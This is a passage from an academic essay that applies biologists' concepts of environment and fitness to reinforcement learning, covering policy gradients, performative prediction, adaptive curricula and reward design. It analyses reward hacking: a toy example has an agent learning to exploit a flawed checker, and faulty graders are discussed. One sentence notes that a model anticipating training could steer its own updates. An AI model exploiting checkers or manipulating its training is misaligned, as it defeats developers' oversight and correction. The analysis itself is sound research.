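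Developers can also log training. If they save the weights, outputs and rewards at regular intervals, they can look for the point at which a behaviour first earned reward. Lewontin asked when swimming and catching fish became problems for the sea lion's ancestor, but nobody was there to record it. Evolutionary psychologists also have no such record of a human trait's environment of evolutionary adaptedness, meaning the combined selection pressures that produced the trait.

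The third difference is that training usually changes one network, whereas natural selection changes a population. Lewontin called a process transformational if each member of a group changes, as every star ages from birth to burning out, and variational if the members stay the same but the group changes because some kinds persist and others disappear. He thought that being variational set organic evolution apart from every other historical process he knew of. A network in training does not reproduce or compete with other networks. The network itself changes, as a star does, but the data guide the change from outside, whereas in Lewontin's transformational theories the outside world does little more than trigger it. The changes also differ from mutations, which are random with respect to need, because the training algorithm calculates which adjustment to each weight would reduce the error.

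The two processes look more alike at a coarser scale. Tanaka and colleagues' equation for P describes a population in which nearly every individual has the same trait and slightly different mutants occasionally replace them. Over many replacements, such a population climbs the fitness gradient much as a network climbs the gradient of expected return, with μ in place of the developers' step size.

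Reinforcement learning also involves variation of a sort, because the model produces many outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more common. Here one can compare the mathematics directly. If a share p of a population is of type A and the rest are of type B, a standard equation for selection is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(w_A − w_B)

where w is the fitness of each type. Tanaka and colleagues' equations for competing predator and prey genotypes have this form. For the earlier model that chose option A with probability p, the slope of expected return was p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B), but this is how fast its single weight moves. Converting it into a change in p brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

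dp/dt ∝ [p(1 − p)]²(r_A − r_B)

Both equations change the mix of types in the same direction and produce the same eventual winner, but starting rare delays a type much more under the simple gradient rule. A type that starts at 1% takes about twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10% under selection, and about eight times as long under the gradient rule. Dividing by the spread of scores within each group, as DeepSeek's rule does, reduces this effect but does not remove it. A rare behaviour with a clear advantage may therefore still be rare when training stops, even where selection of the same strength would have made it common.

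## The middle view: the environment is relative to possible behaviour, not to the outcome

Lewontin was right that a biologist can hardly say what problem an environment poses without mentioning some organism. But this makes an explanation circular only if the biologist mentions what the organism's descendants ended up doing, rather than just what the organism could do. The five-part description of a Markov decision process already makes this distinction, since it includes the actions available to the learner but not the policy.

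### Three senses of "environment"

Robert Brandon's three concepts of environment, which Millstein (2014) sets out in *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, make this middle position more exact. The *external environment* is everything outside the organism, living or not. The *ecological environment* is the part of the external environment that affects the fitness of a given type of organism. The *selective environment* is the part that affects the relative fitness of competing types.

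*Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection* (Jeler, 2024) illustrates the three kinds of environment with a hill on which two types of plant, X and Y, grow on both the sunny south side and the shadier north side. Suppose X leaves 20 seeds on the south side and 10 on the north, while Y leaves 10 and 5. The two sides are different external environments because they differ in sunlight, and different ecological environments because both types do worse in the shade. But X leaves twice as many seeds as Y on both sides, so the whole hill is one selective environment. If Y left 9 seeds on the north side instead of 5, X's advantage would be large in the sun and slight in the shade, and Brandon would count two selective environments.

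Antonovics, Ellstrand and Brandon argued in 1988 that biologists can explain something by natural selection only if they compare types in the same environment, or at least in environments that affect the types' relative fitness in the same way. If one plant grows on good soil and another on poor soil, the plant on good soil will probably grow larger and leave more seed. That difference comes from the soil, so it isn't evidence that the plants themselves differ.

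Jeler notices a risk of circularity. An environment counts as selective only if the types in it differ in relative fitness, so it is true almost by definition that selection happens in selective environments. Brandon's more substantial claim is that each process of selection occurs within a single *homogeneous* selective environment, where the relative fitnesses of the types are the same throughout.

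### The same distinctions in training

Brandon wrote about organisms, but his terms apply fairly directly to training. The external environment is the files and the code. A policy's ecological environment consists of the features of the files and code that change its expected return. The selective environment consists of the features that change how policies compare with each other. A programmer's comment in the reward code belongs only to the external environment, because no model receives it as input and it doesn't affect any score.

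If the developers add one point to the total reward for every attempt, every policy's expected return goes up by one, but the ranking and the gaps between policies stay the same. This changes the ecological environment but not the selective one. In a theorem prover that loses one point per step, adding a point for every step would change the selective environment too, because it would cancel the penalty and long proofs would score as well as short ones.

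Answers to different questions are like the two plants. A right answer to an easy question gets a higher reward than a wrong answer to a hard one, but the difference may come entirely from the questions. DeepSeek's update rule compares each answer's score with those of the fifteen other answers to the same question, which is like growing all the plants in the same soil. If the checker gave every answer to one question an extra point, the group's mean would also rise by a point and no answer's advantage would change.

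Most training mixes different tasks, and policies may rank differently on each. Suppose policy A solves every mathematics problem and no coding problems, B does the reverse, and C solves 60% of both. If half the problems are mathematics, C has the highest expected return, at 0.6 against 0.5 for A and B. If 70% are mathematics, A does best, at 0.7. The proportions affect which policy does best, so they are part of the selective environment.

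The biologist Richard Levins called an environment *fine-grained* if organisms move freely among its patches during their lives, and *coarse-grained* if each spends its life in one patch. According to Millstein, fine-grained environments tend to favour one type that does best on average, whereas coarse-grained ones allow different types to specialise. A single network that trains on a shuffled mixture of tasks is in a fine-grained environment. Brandon would call that environment selectively homogeneous, because every policy meets the tasks in the same proportions.

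### Fitness as a disposition

These definitions use the word "fitness", which brings back the circularity that Lewontin complained of. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, note that Karl Popper called evolutionary theory unfalsifiable for the same reason. Defining fitness as the number of offspring an organism actually has also gives the wrong answer in some cases. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, the other twin is fitter by this definition, although the two animals did not differ.

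Many philosophers of biology reply with the *propensity interpretation*, which Brandon proposed in 1978 and Mills and Beatty in 1979. On this view, fitness is an organism's probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce in a given environment. Doulcier and colleagues compare it to the fragility of a vase, which is still fragile if it happens to survive a fall or is never dropped. The number of offspring is then evidence of fitness and not its definition, so "the fitter type spread" can be false, because the fitter type sometimes loses through bad luck, which biologists call drift.

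Expected return plays the same role for a learned system. A policy that gets a quarter of its answers right, with one point for each right answer, has an expected return of 0.25 per answer. In groups of sixteen it averages four right answers, but about one group in a hundred contains none. Such a group doesn't lower the policy's expected return, just as the lightning didn't lower the twin's fitness. Expected return, J(π), is also defined for policies that nobody ever trains.

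"Training favoured A over B because A has the higher expected return" is therefore a claim that could be wrong. Running both policies on the same tasks might show that B has the higher return. Or A might have the higher return, but training may have favoured it for another reason, for example because the initial weights were already close to it. The explanation refers to behaviour, but it doesn't assume that training produced A.

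Developers can use this reply more easily than biologists can. Doulcier and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a propensity directly, and that biologists rarely know how an organism's physical properties determine how many offspring it will have. Biologists often have to infer fitness from the same offspring numbers they want to explain, whereas a developer with a programmed reward can run the checker.

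Byerly objects in *Fitness As a Function* that the propensity interpretation misses the distinction between two senses of "fitness". Population geneticists commonly mean the actual rate at which a genotype increases, while Darwin meant how well adapted an organism is. "Training selected for X" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that X became more common during the run, or that policies that do X have a higher expected return. In the experiment with randomly assigned rewards, the models changed although the rewards favoured no behaviour over any other, so only the first meaning could apply.

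Doulcier and colleagues describe other philosophers who hold that fitness figures only summarise a vast number of individual births and deaths and cause nothing. This view has some force for training, because the update rule uses the rewards of particular outputs and never uses J. But J can make the explanation informative without being a cause. The policy and the specification together determine how probable each reward is, and J is the probability-weighted average of those rewards. Changing the checker would change both J and the rewards that the update rule receives.

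### Which policies to compare

The selective environment contains only the features that make a difference between competing types, so its contents depend on which types are competing. Suppose a faulty checker gives full marks to blank answers. The fault affects how policies rank only if at least one of those being compared submits a blank answer, in which case it may matter more than anything else in the specification. Whether a reward can be gamed likewise depends on the set of policies.

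Biologists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard in England and Maxime Lamotte in France disagreed about why colonies of the grove snail differ in colour. Thrushes have more trouble finding snails that match the ground, so different colours do well in different places. Lamotte included sites with mixed vegetation. Cain and Sheppard avoided them because they thought the effects of selection in different parts of a large colony would tend to cancel out.

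Millstein argues that neither Brandon's concepts nor Levins's can settle the dispute, because neither of them said where an environment ends. She imagines seven patches of ground in three colours, with snails that move between some patches but not others. The same ground contains seven environments, three, or one, depending on where a biologist draws the boundaries. The choice matters because biologists predict different outcomes for fine-grained and coarse-grained environments.

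Millstein uses the population to draw the boundary. She defines a population as the largest group of organisms of one species that interact with each other, by competing, cooperating or mating, at much higher rates than they do with outsiders. Jeler agrees that biologists have to identify the population before they can mark out its environment, but disagrees that each population undergoes only one process of selection. He cites a valley with an abandoned copper mine, where copper-tolerant grass does better on the contaminated soil, ordinary grass does better on the clean soil around it, and the wind carries genes between them. This is one process of selection under Millstein's rule but two under Brandon's. Jeler observes that plants struggle against the soil as well as against one another, and he suggests a weaker rule under which biologists may treat part of a population separately.

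Millstein's solution would be a problem for the middle view, because her populations consist of organisms that *actually* interact. The nearest equivalent in training is the set of outputs that the update rule compares, such as the sixteen answers in one of DeepSeek's groups. The current policy generated those answers, so a selective environment with this boundary depends on behaviour that training has already produced.

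To avoid this, someone has to choose the set of policies in advance. They could include every policy that the network can represent with some setting of its weights. This set doesn't depend on the outcome, but training would never reach nearly all of the policies in it. A set limited to the policies that training could reach from the initial weights would be better for predicting the outcome but worse for defining the environment. It is also hard to see how anyone could identify those policies without running the training many times.

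The choice of policy set also matters less than it does in biology. Adding a third policy to the set changes which features of the specification are worth listing, but it normally doesn't change the expected returns of the first two. The exception is training in which learners compete, as when two copies of a program play each other at chess, because each player's return then depends on its opponent.

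The middle view's selective environment is similar to a biological niche, but not identical. Rouse, in *Niches and Niche Construction in Biology and Scientific Practice*, reports Rose Trappes's observation that a selective niche covers only the effects an environment actually has on a population, whereas ecologists' fundamental niche covers all the conditions, actual or possible, in which an organism could persist. The middle view also involves possibilities, but it holds the conditions fixed and varies the policies.

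Sometimes a new type begins to use something that its rivals cannot. In *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity*, Desmond gives the example of bark beetles that overcome the defences of living trees by attacking in large numbers. Living trees now affect the fitness of these beetles but not that of beetles that don't cooperate. Desmond concludes that the two kinds no longer entirely share a selective environment, at least at first, and that their fitnesses are not commensurable. He gives orcas and krill as an extreme case.

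A coding model that starts using a search tool is in some ways like the cooperating beetles, but it has the same reward function as a model that never searches, so their returns remain comparable. Before any model had tried searching, J also already assigned a value to policies that search.

### Whether one number is enough

Doulcier and colleagues argue that no single number can be a general measure of fitness that both explains past success and predicts future success in any environment. If they are right, an account that gives J the role of fitness might seem to have the same problem.

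A die that lands only on one or six, equally often, has the same average score as a fair die, 3.5, so the average isn't enough to tell whether a die is loaded. When there are only two possible outcomes, as with a coin, the average determines the whole distribution. The average is therefore enough to describe results from a pass-or-fail checker when there is one question, but not when there are many. Suppose one policy always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question half the time. Both have an expected return, J, of 0.5. Under DeepSeek's rule, the reward never changes the first policy, because its answers to each question always tie, but it nearly always changes the second. Telling the two policies apart requires their success rates on each question as well as J.

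The next difficulty is irreversible change, which Doulcier and colleagues illustrate with a game. A red coin lands heads 90% of the time and a blue coin 10%. A die decides which coin the player tosses, and each head earns a point. If the player rolls the die before every toss, the average score per toss settles at 0.5. If the player rolls only once, at the start, the average settles near 0.9 or near 0.1, so 0.5 is a bad prediction either way. Moths are in the same position as the player who rolls once if a factory permanently blackens the trees in their forest. An average over pale and dark forests then includes pale forests that the moths will never encounter again.

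If the factory might close and the trees turn pale again, the average holds in the long run. But over that time moths also mutate from one colour to the other, so it makes no difference which colour a lineage started with. The problem is worse because organisms also change their surroundings. Cyanobacteria put oxygen into the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and comparing their fitness with that of mammals would require a period long enough for even that change to reverse. Over such a period, Doulcier and colleagues argue, every organism would have the same fitness.

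They think the propensity interpretation can still work, and recommend measuring fitness over a limited set of environments, each of which can change into any of the others, and over a time too short for mutation to matter. Biologists who use a family of methods called adaptive dynamics already do something like this. They calculate fitness over short periods and combine the results to follow evolution over longer ones.

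J(π) is already limited in this way, because it is the average score of a fixed policy under a fixed specification. A policy may make an irreversible mistake during one attempt at a task, but training usually starts each attempt afresh. Doulcier and colleagues note that the average over many separate plays of the single-roll game does settle at a predictable value, and J is an average of that kind.

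An entire training run is more like one play of the single-roll game. In the earlier example of a task with sub-tasks, the same reward favoured the correct sub-task or the wrong one, depending on how often the starting model chose each. One could not predict where training would take the starting policy from its expected return alone. If developers refit a learned reward partway through, each stage has its own function J, and following the whole run requires joining the stages together, as biologists do in adaptive dynamics.

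A specification also has to settle how far ahead to look. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity interpretation on the condition that fitness is relative to a particular environment, a particular population and a specified number of generations. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ partly settles the time horizon by determining how much later rewards count. Suppose one policy earns one point immediately and another earns three points two steps later. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.75 and the first policy ranks higher. If γ is 0.9, it is worth 2.43 and the second policy ranks higher. Developers have to choose γ before they can calculate a return, whereas biologists have no value of γ to look up in nature.

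### A function too large to write out

Even with the policies, the reward and γ settled, nobody could write J out as a list of every policy's return. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the number of possible settings has about 4.8 billion digits. If specifying the selective environment required such a list, it would be impossible.

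However, a rule can define a function without listing its values. The rules of multiplication fit in a few pages but cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. Similarly, a short task generator and checker determine the expected return of every policy in the set.

People can also estimate J for any policy they can run. If a policy gets a quarter of its answers right, a sample of 10,000 answers will usually give an estimate within one percentage point of its true success rate. People can often test whether a particular feature belongs to the selective environment, too. For example, they can remove the point awarded for correct format, rescore the same stored answers and check whether the ranking of the policies changes. None of this requires training a policy first, since the answers could come from an old model or from people.

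Listing the features that matter requires someone to have thought of them. Such a list would have left out the fault in Kripner and Straka's Lean interface until somebody noticed it. Sampling can miss such things too. If a policy uses a trick once in a million attempts, a sample of 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of containing it, although the checker already gives the trick a score and a longer run might make it common.

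## How a model's behaviour changes the data it is trained on

A network trained on a frozen corpus has no influence on the data it receives next. In most other kinds of training, the data depend causally, to some degree, on a model's behaviour. The dependence is weak if an earlier model wrote a few sentences of the corpus, and strong if a program builds new tasks around the network's failures. The stronger the dependence, the less developers can say beforehand about the data a model will be trained on.

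With a frozen corpus, training moves the weights in the direction

Σ D(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), summed over all contexts x and continuations y

D(x, y) is how often continuation y follows context x in the corpus, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that increases the probability of y fastest. Only the second factor depends on the model's current weights.

### Text that earlier models wrote

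A training corpus can contain models' outputs and still stay fixed during training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on answers from a larger one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, after discarding the wrong answers. In a second condition, each small model learned from correct answers it had written before training began. Nothing the small models did during training changed either set of answers.

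If a company releases a chatbot and later collects web text to train its successor, the new corpus will probably include some of the chatbot's answers. It may also include articles about the chatbot, so the successor may learn about AI systems partly from complaints about the earlier model's habits. The successor has no influence on any of this text. The learner's behaviour has therefore changed its training data only if "the learner" means the whole series of models rather than one network.

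### Retraining on the consequences

A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *performative* for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, and works out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data it has influenced.

Their main device is the *distribution map*, D(θ). For each setting θ of the model's weights, it gives the distribution of data that results from putting that model to use. For an ordinary frozen corpus, D(θ) is the same whatever θ is. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point z, then its average loss on the data it brings about is

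PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Developers who retrain whenever new data arrive do not minimise this quantity directly. They take the data that the last model, θₜ, brought about and find the best weights for those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *stable* if this step returns the same model, and *optimal* if no other model has a lower PR.

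A biased coin shows that a stable model need not be optimal. A feature X, either +1 or −1, tilts the coin towards heads or tails. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction itself adds to the tilt. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A developer who starts with θ = 0 observes a tilt of 0.2 and retrains the model to match. Using that model raises the tilt to 0.24. After another retraining it reaches 0.248, and further rounds bring it towards the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. There, when X is +1, the model predicts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability.

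The optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. A model with this θ predicts heads with a probability of 83% when the true probability is 77%. But its prediction shifts the coin so far from even that its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188.

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data distribution can move when the weights change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and smoothness, β, is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable point. In the coin example, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to that point.

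Otherwise retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. A traffic forecast that every driver acted on would work like this, because forecasting a jam would empty the road. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence isn't guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This makes sense because two networks with different weights but identical predictions would have the same effect on a bank's customers.

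### The policy gradient

On-policy reinforcement learning doesn't need a release and a reaction from the world, because the model's outputs become its training data at once. The *policy gradient*, the formula on which update rules like DeepSeek's are built, shows where the model's behaviour enters. Expected return is J(π) = Σ ρ(τ | π) G(τ), and only ρ, the probability of each sequence, depends on the weights. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and the logarithm of ρ is a sum:

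log ρ(τ | π) = log μ(s₀) + log π(a₀ | s₀) + log P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

The weights affect only the terms with π in them, so the others drop out of the slope:

∇J = Σ ρ(τ | π) G(τ) [∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …]

Developers therefore don't need a formula for P. They let the policy act, and each sequence turns up as often as ρ makes it. If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), one can group the terms by state:

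∇J = Σ d_π(s) π(a | s) Q_π(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), summed over all states s and actions a

Here d_π(s) is the *visitation frequency*, the average number of times the policy visits state s in one attempt. Q_π(s, a) is the average total reward after the policy takes action a in that state. The policy's frequencies, d_π(s) π(a | s), replace the corpus frequencies D(x, y). The policy also affects Q_π, because the reward that follows an action depends on the policy's later actions.

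In DeepSeek's run, the model did not affect which questions the developers collected. But every partly written answer also counts as a state, and each of these states occurred in training only as often as the model wrote it.

### The two rooms

A small invented example separates the two effects. An agent can enter an ordinary room, which always pays 1, or a room with a flawed checker. In the flawed room, exploiting the checker pays 2 and anything else pays 0. The agent enters the flawed room with probability p and exploits the checker there with probability q. Its expected return and the two slopes are

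J = (1 − p) × 1 + p × q × 2 = 1 − p + 2pq

dJ/dp = 2q − 1

dJ/dq = 2p

At q = 0.1, dJ/dp is −0.8, so training makes the agent enter the flawed room less often. At q = 0.6, dJ/dp is +0.2, so training makes the agent enter it more often. The specification is the same in both cases. Entering the room is worth more at q = 0.6 because the agent is better at exploiting the checker, and this effect works through Q_π. Visitation frequency affects the other slope, dJ/dq, which is proportional to p. If the agent rarely enters the room, training does little to make it better at exploiting the checker.

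At p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the agent samples an exploit about once in 1,000 episodes. DeepSeek's run produced 512 outputs per step, so at that rate an exploit would have appeared about every second step. In a group of sixteen where the other fifteen outputs all earned 1, the exploit would have an advantage of about 3.9, which would strongly reinforce it. But roughly 98% of groups would contain no exploit.

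Suppose that one weight sets p and another sets q, each through the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), and that training follows the exact slope of J. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 first learns to avoid the flawed room, and p falls to about 0.07 by the time q reaches 0.5. The slope with respect to p then changes sign, so the agent returns to the room and ends up exploiting the checker nearly every time. Someone who looked at the data halfway through training could easily conclude that this environment discourages exploits.

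An agent that starts at p = 0.01 would in principle follow the same course, but its p would first fall to about 0.0003. A real run, which learns from samples, would probably end before the pressure reversed. As in the earlier example with sub-tasks, the outcome depends largely on where the agent starts. A model that anticipates how training will respond to its outputs may also influence its updates by choosing what to output.

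### On-policy data against fixed data

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback. They compared training on fixed answers from the larger Llama model with on-policy reinforcement learning that used the same kind of group comparison as DeepSeek. They trained the models on one task at a time, then tested them on that task and several others. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points of accuracy. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and in Countdown the model must find a sum that reaches a target number.

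| Task trained on | Fixed data: gain on the task | Fixed data: average loss on other tasks | On-policy: gain on the task | On-policy: average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means the model improved slightly on the other tasks. Fixed data gave the larger gain on IFEval, but the model lost much of its ability on the other tasks every time it learned from fixed data.

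Models also forgot other tasks when they learned from their own earlier answers, so the larger model's unfamiliar style doesn't seem to fully explain these losses. When a smaller Llama model with about a billion weights learned MMLU from answers it had written before training, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points for on-policy training. Chen and colleagues then had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and most of the forgetting disappeared. In both conditions, the models learned in the same way from answers they had written themselves, so forgetting seems to depend on when the answers were written, because data from the initial policy become out of date as the policy changes.

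Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary training on fixed answers by lowering the probability of bad outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this effect separately from that of the data source. They compared four methods on science questions, using on-policy or fixed data, each with and without learning from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods gave similar results, as did the two fixed-data methods, so learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

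But a model can get this benefit without live feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second model on saved outputs from one that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and it learned as much and forgot as little as the first. In a toy task, they used no on-policy run at all. A small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "8" was an acceptable answer to a picture of a 4. The researchers calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the starting network's outputs. Training on these fixed labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

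This supports the view that the environment can be specified independently of the model's behaviour, because those labels follow from the task and the initial weights, which both exist before training. They could be calculated because the task was so simple. For a large language model, the practical way to get such data is probably to let the model generate them.

### Learners that write each other's tasks

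In all of these experiments, people chose the questions. In self-play, a learner's opponent or task-setter is also learning. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes two such systems for language models. Absolute Zero learns to propose tasks and to solve them, and R-Zero trains a Challenger to propose tasks near the limit of what a Solver can do.

*SPADE* (2026) gives the task-setter's reward in more detail. An Environment Designer writes executable environments, and a Reasoning Agent earns reward for solving them correctly. The Designer's reward is

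0.4 × regret + 0.6 × difficulty score

Regret is how much better the Reasoning Agent does with hints than without them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The difficulty score is highest when the Agent solves an environment between 40% and 60% of the time, and it falls linearly outside that range. If the Agent goes from solving an environment half the time to solving it 90% of the time, the Designer receives a lower difficulty score for the same code.

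The developers can write this formula down before either learner has done anything. But to calculate the Designer's expected return, they also have to specify which Reasoning Agent it faces, because the Agent's behaviour is part of the Designer's environment. The same applies when two chess programs play each other.

### Curricula that follow the learner

Choosing tasks to suit the learner is older than these language-model systems. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes environments in which developers leave some parts open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. An *environment policy*, Λ, fills in the open parts. It takes any policy π and returns a distribution over finished environments.

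The simplest Λ ignores π and places the walls at random, which rarely produces an interesting maze. Another chooses the environment in which π earns least, and this tends to produce mazes that nobody could solve. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, avoids both problems by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. It chooses mazes to maximise

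regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

If the reward for solving a maze is 1, regret is 0 for impossible mazes, which neither agent solves, and for trivial mazes, which both solve. A maze that only the antagonist can solve has a regret of 1 until the protagonist learns to solve it too. After that, the maze generator gets no reward for repeating it.

The curriculum adds to the feedback that on-policy training already has. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, separate the two sources. In simplified notation, the frequency with which the learner meets a situation s is

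d(s) = Σ C(ℓ) d_π(s | ℓ), summed over all levels ℓ

C(ℓ) is the probability that the curriculum picks level ℓ, and d_π(s | ℓ) is how often the policy reaches s on that level. If a developer picks levels at random from a fixed generator, C stays the same but d_π still changes as the policy learns. An adaptive curriculum changes C as well. It also keeps a record of earlier levels and scores, so its next choice depends on that record as well as on the learner. An adaptive curriculum fits Lewontin's coupled equations better than on-policy training on a fixed set of tasks does.

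Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether a learner can keep benefiting from such a curriculum. They used Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, and a method that replays the levels on which the learner does better than it had predicted. On the most complex tasks, the method kept prioritizing levels that the learner rarely solved and was learning little from. When the researchers kept the same curriculum rule but changed the learner, chiefly by limiting how large its weights could grow, it solved more levels at all three degrees of complexity they tried. The rule's earlier results were therefore poorer partly because of the network being trained.

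Some adaptive rules are very short. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the next difficulty from the current one by

next difficulty = current difficulty + β × (success rate − τ)

and keeps the result between zero and a maximum. With β = 2 and τ = 0.5, a learner that succeeds in six attempts out of eight moves the difficulty up by 0.5, and one that succeeds twice moves it down by 0.5. The same system sends an environment to a person for review if the reward from a learned judge keeps rising while a separate check on quality stays flat. The developers can fix in advance when this happens, but not what the reviewer will decide.

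*DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulator for delivery agents, adapts the content of the tasks too. After every 200 training attempts, it updates its estimate of how often the current policy fails at obeying traffic rules, getting round obstacles and planning several orders together. It then directs 70% of the training groups at the weaker skills and draws the other 30% from the ordinary mixture of tasks. For example, a policy that keeps trying to drive down a blocked street will soon be given more tasks with blocked streets.

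*EnvHarness*, from August 2026, makes the policy an explicit input. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, write the training environment as

E′ = H(E, t; π)

where E is an existing environment, t is a task in it and π is the current policy. H adds layers of code around E without altering the code inside. One kind of layer, a Stage, changes where an attempt begins. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, a Stage can hide the mug in a drawer first. A Contract changes what the agent can see or do, for example by cutting the description of the room after two sentences. A third kind, a Chain, joins two environments together, but the automatic version of the system doesn't use it.

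EnvRigger, a program that uses a language model, chooses the layers by running the policy on the task and looking for recurring faults in its successes and failures. It then writes layers aimed at those faults and runs the policy again in the altered environment. If the new version is impossible or too easy, EnvRigger rejects or rewrites it. The original environment's program still scores the result, so Stages and Contracts change how the policy can succeed but not what counts as success.

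In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On familiar types of task, the model succeeded 87.9% of the time after training in the altered environments, compared with 81.4% after training in the originals. On unfamiliar types, its success rate was slightly lower after training in the altered environments, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%.

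Most of the other experiments left the model's weights unchanged and gave it written advice drawn from its attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the model's success rate was 54.8% with advice from 300 environments aimed at its current weaknesses and 52.1% with advice from 300 unaltered environments. Results in the main comparison on the same benchmark had standard deviations of about 2.6 points, so this 2.7-point difference is only weak evidence that aiming environments at the model's weaknesses helps.

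EnvHarness separates causal from definitional dependence. EnvRigger hides the mug because of what one policy did, but the resulting Stage is just a list of actions: take the mug, open the drawer, put it in, close the drawer. Huang and colleagues note that any policy can train with the same layer. The function H is harder to state because it includes EnvRigger's language model, and nobody can tell from that model's weights which layers it will write for a given policy.

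### A rule fixed in advance

A defender of independent specification can accept all these cases and reply that the rule producing the data was fixed in advance. D(θ), Λ(π) and H(E, t; π) are defined for every possible model. Perdomo and colleagues assume this in their theory, where the map D itself "remains fixed" and the same model must produce the same distribution each time it is deployed. *DeliveryGym* similarly keeps its city layouts and task-generation rules fixed while the mixture of tasks changes.

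This answers the charge of circularity well, because a model that ends up with hard tasks got them by doing well under a rule that could have given it easy ones.

Even on this reply, the rule alone doesn't describe what a particular model learned from. Obando-Ceron and colleagues observe that one curriculum rule can produce different training distributions for different learners. Two companies could publish identical environment code but have trained their models on largely different tasks. To explain one model's habits, a researcher would need both the code and a record of the training run, and the model's earlier behaviour would have shaped part of that record.

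The reply is weaker where nobody wrote the rule. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the people who deploy a model do not know D, though for some problems they can model it. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines by an amount that follows from the bank's scoring formula. A company has no such formula for predicting what people will write online after it releases a chatbot. The same chatbot might also lead to different data if the company released it again two years later, because the earlier text would still be online and people would have become used to such systems. A larger function could take the current state of the web as another input, but the company would have to estimate that function from past releases, whereas the developers of *DeliveryGym* can read theirs in the source code.

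## Whether a reward can be written without watching what it produces

Anyone can read a programmed reward in its source code, but developers have often rewritten that code several times after seeing what earlier versions taught a policy to do. This design dependence doesn't stop anyone from stating the finished reward without mentioning behaviour, but perhaps nobody could have arrived at it without observing behaviour.

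### Trial and error

The reward that matches a goal most closely often gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else. If an untrained policy never succeeds, all its attempts get the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving a robot's hand towards an object. Then they train a policy, watch it and adjust the rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that this was how rewards were designed for all eight publications on self-driving cars whose authors described their process. Of the ten papers it examined most closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an attempt. For the other nine, the researchers had to ask the authors.

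Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, over half of them doctoral students, design a reward for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

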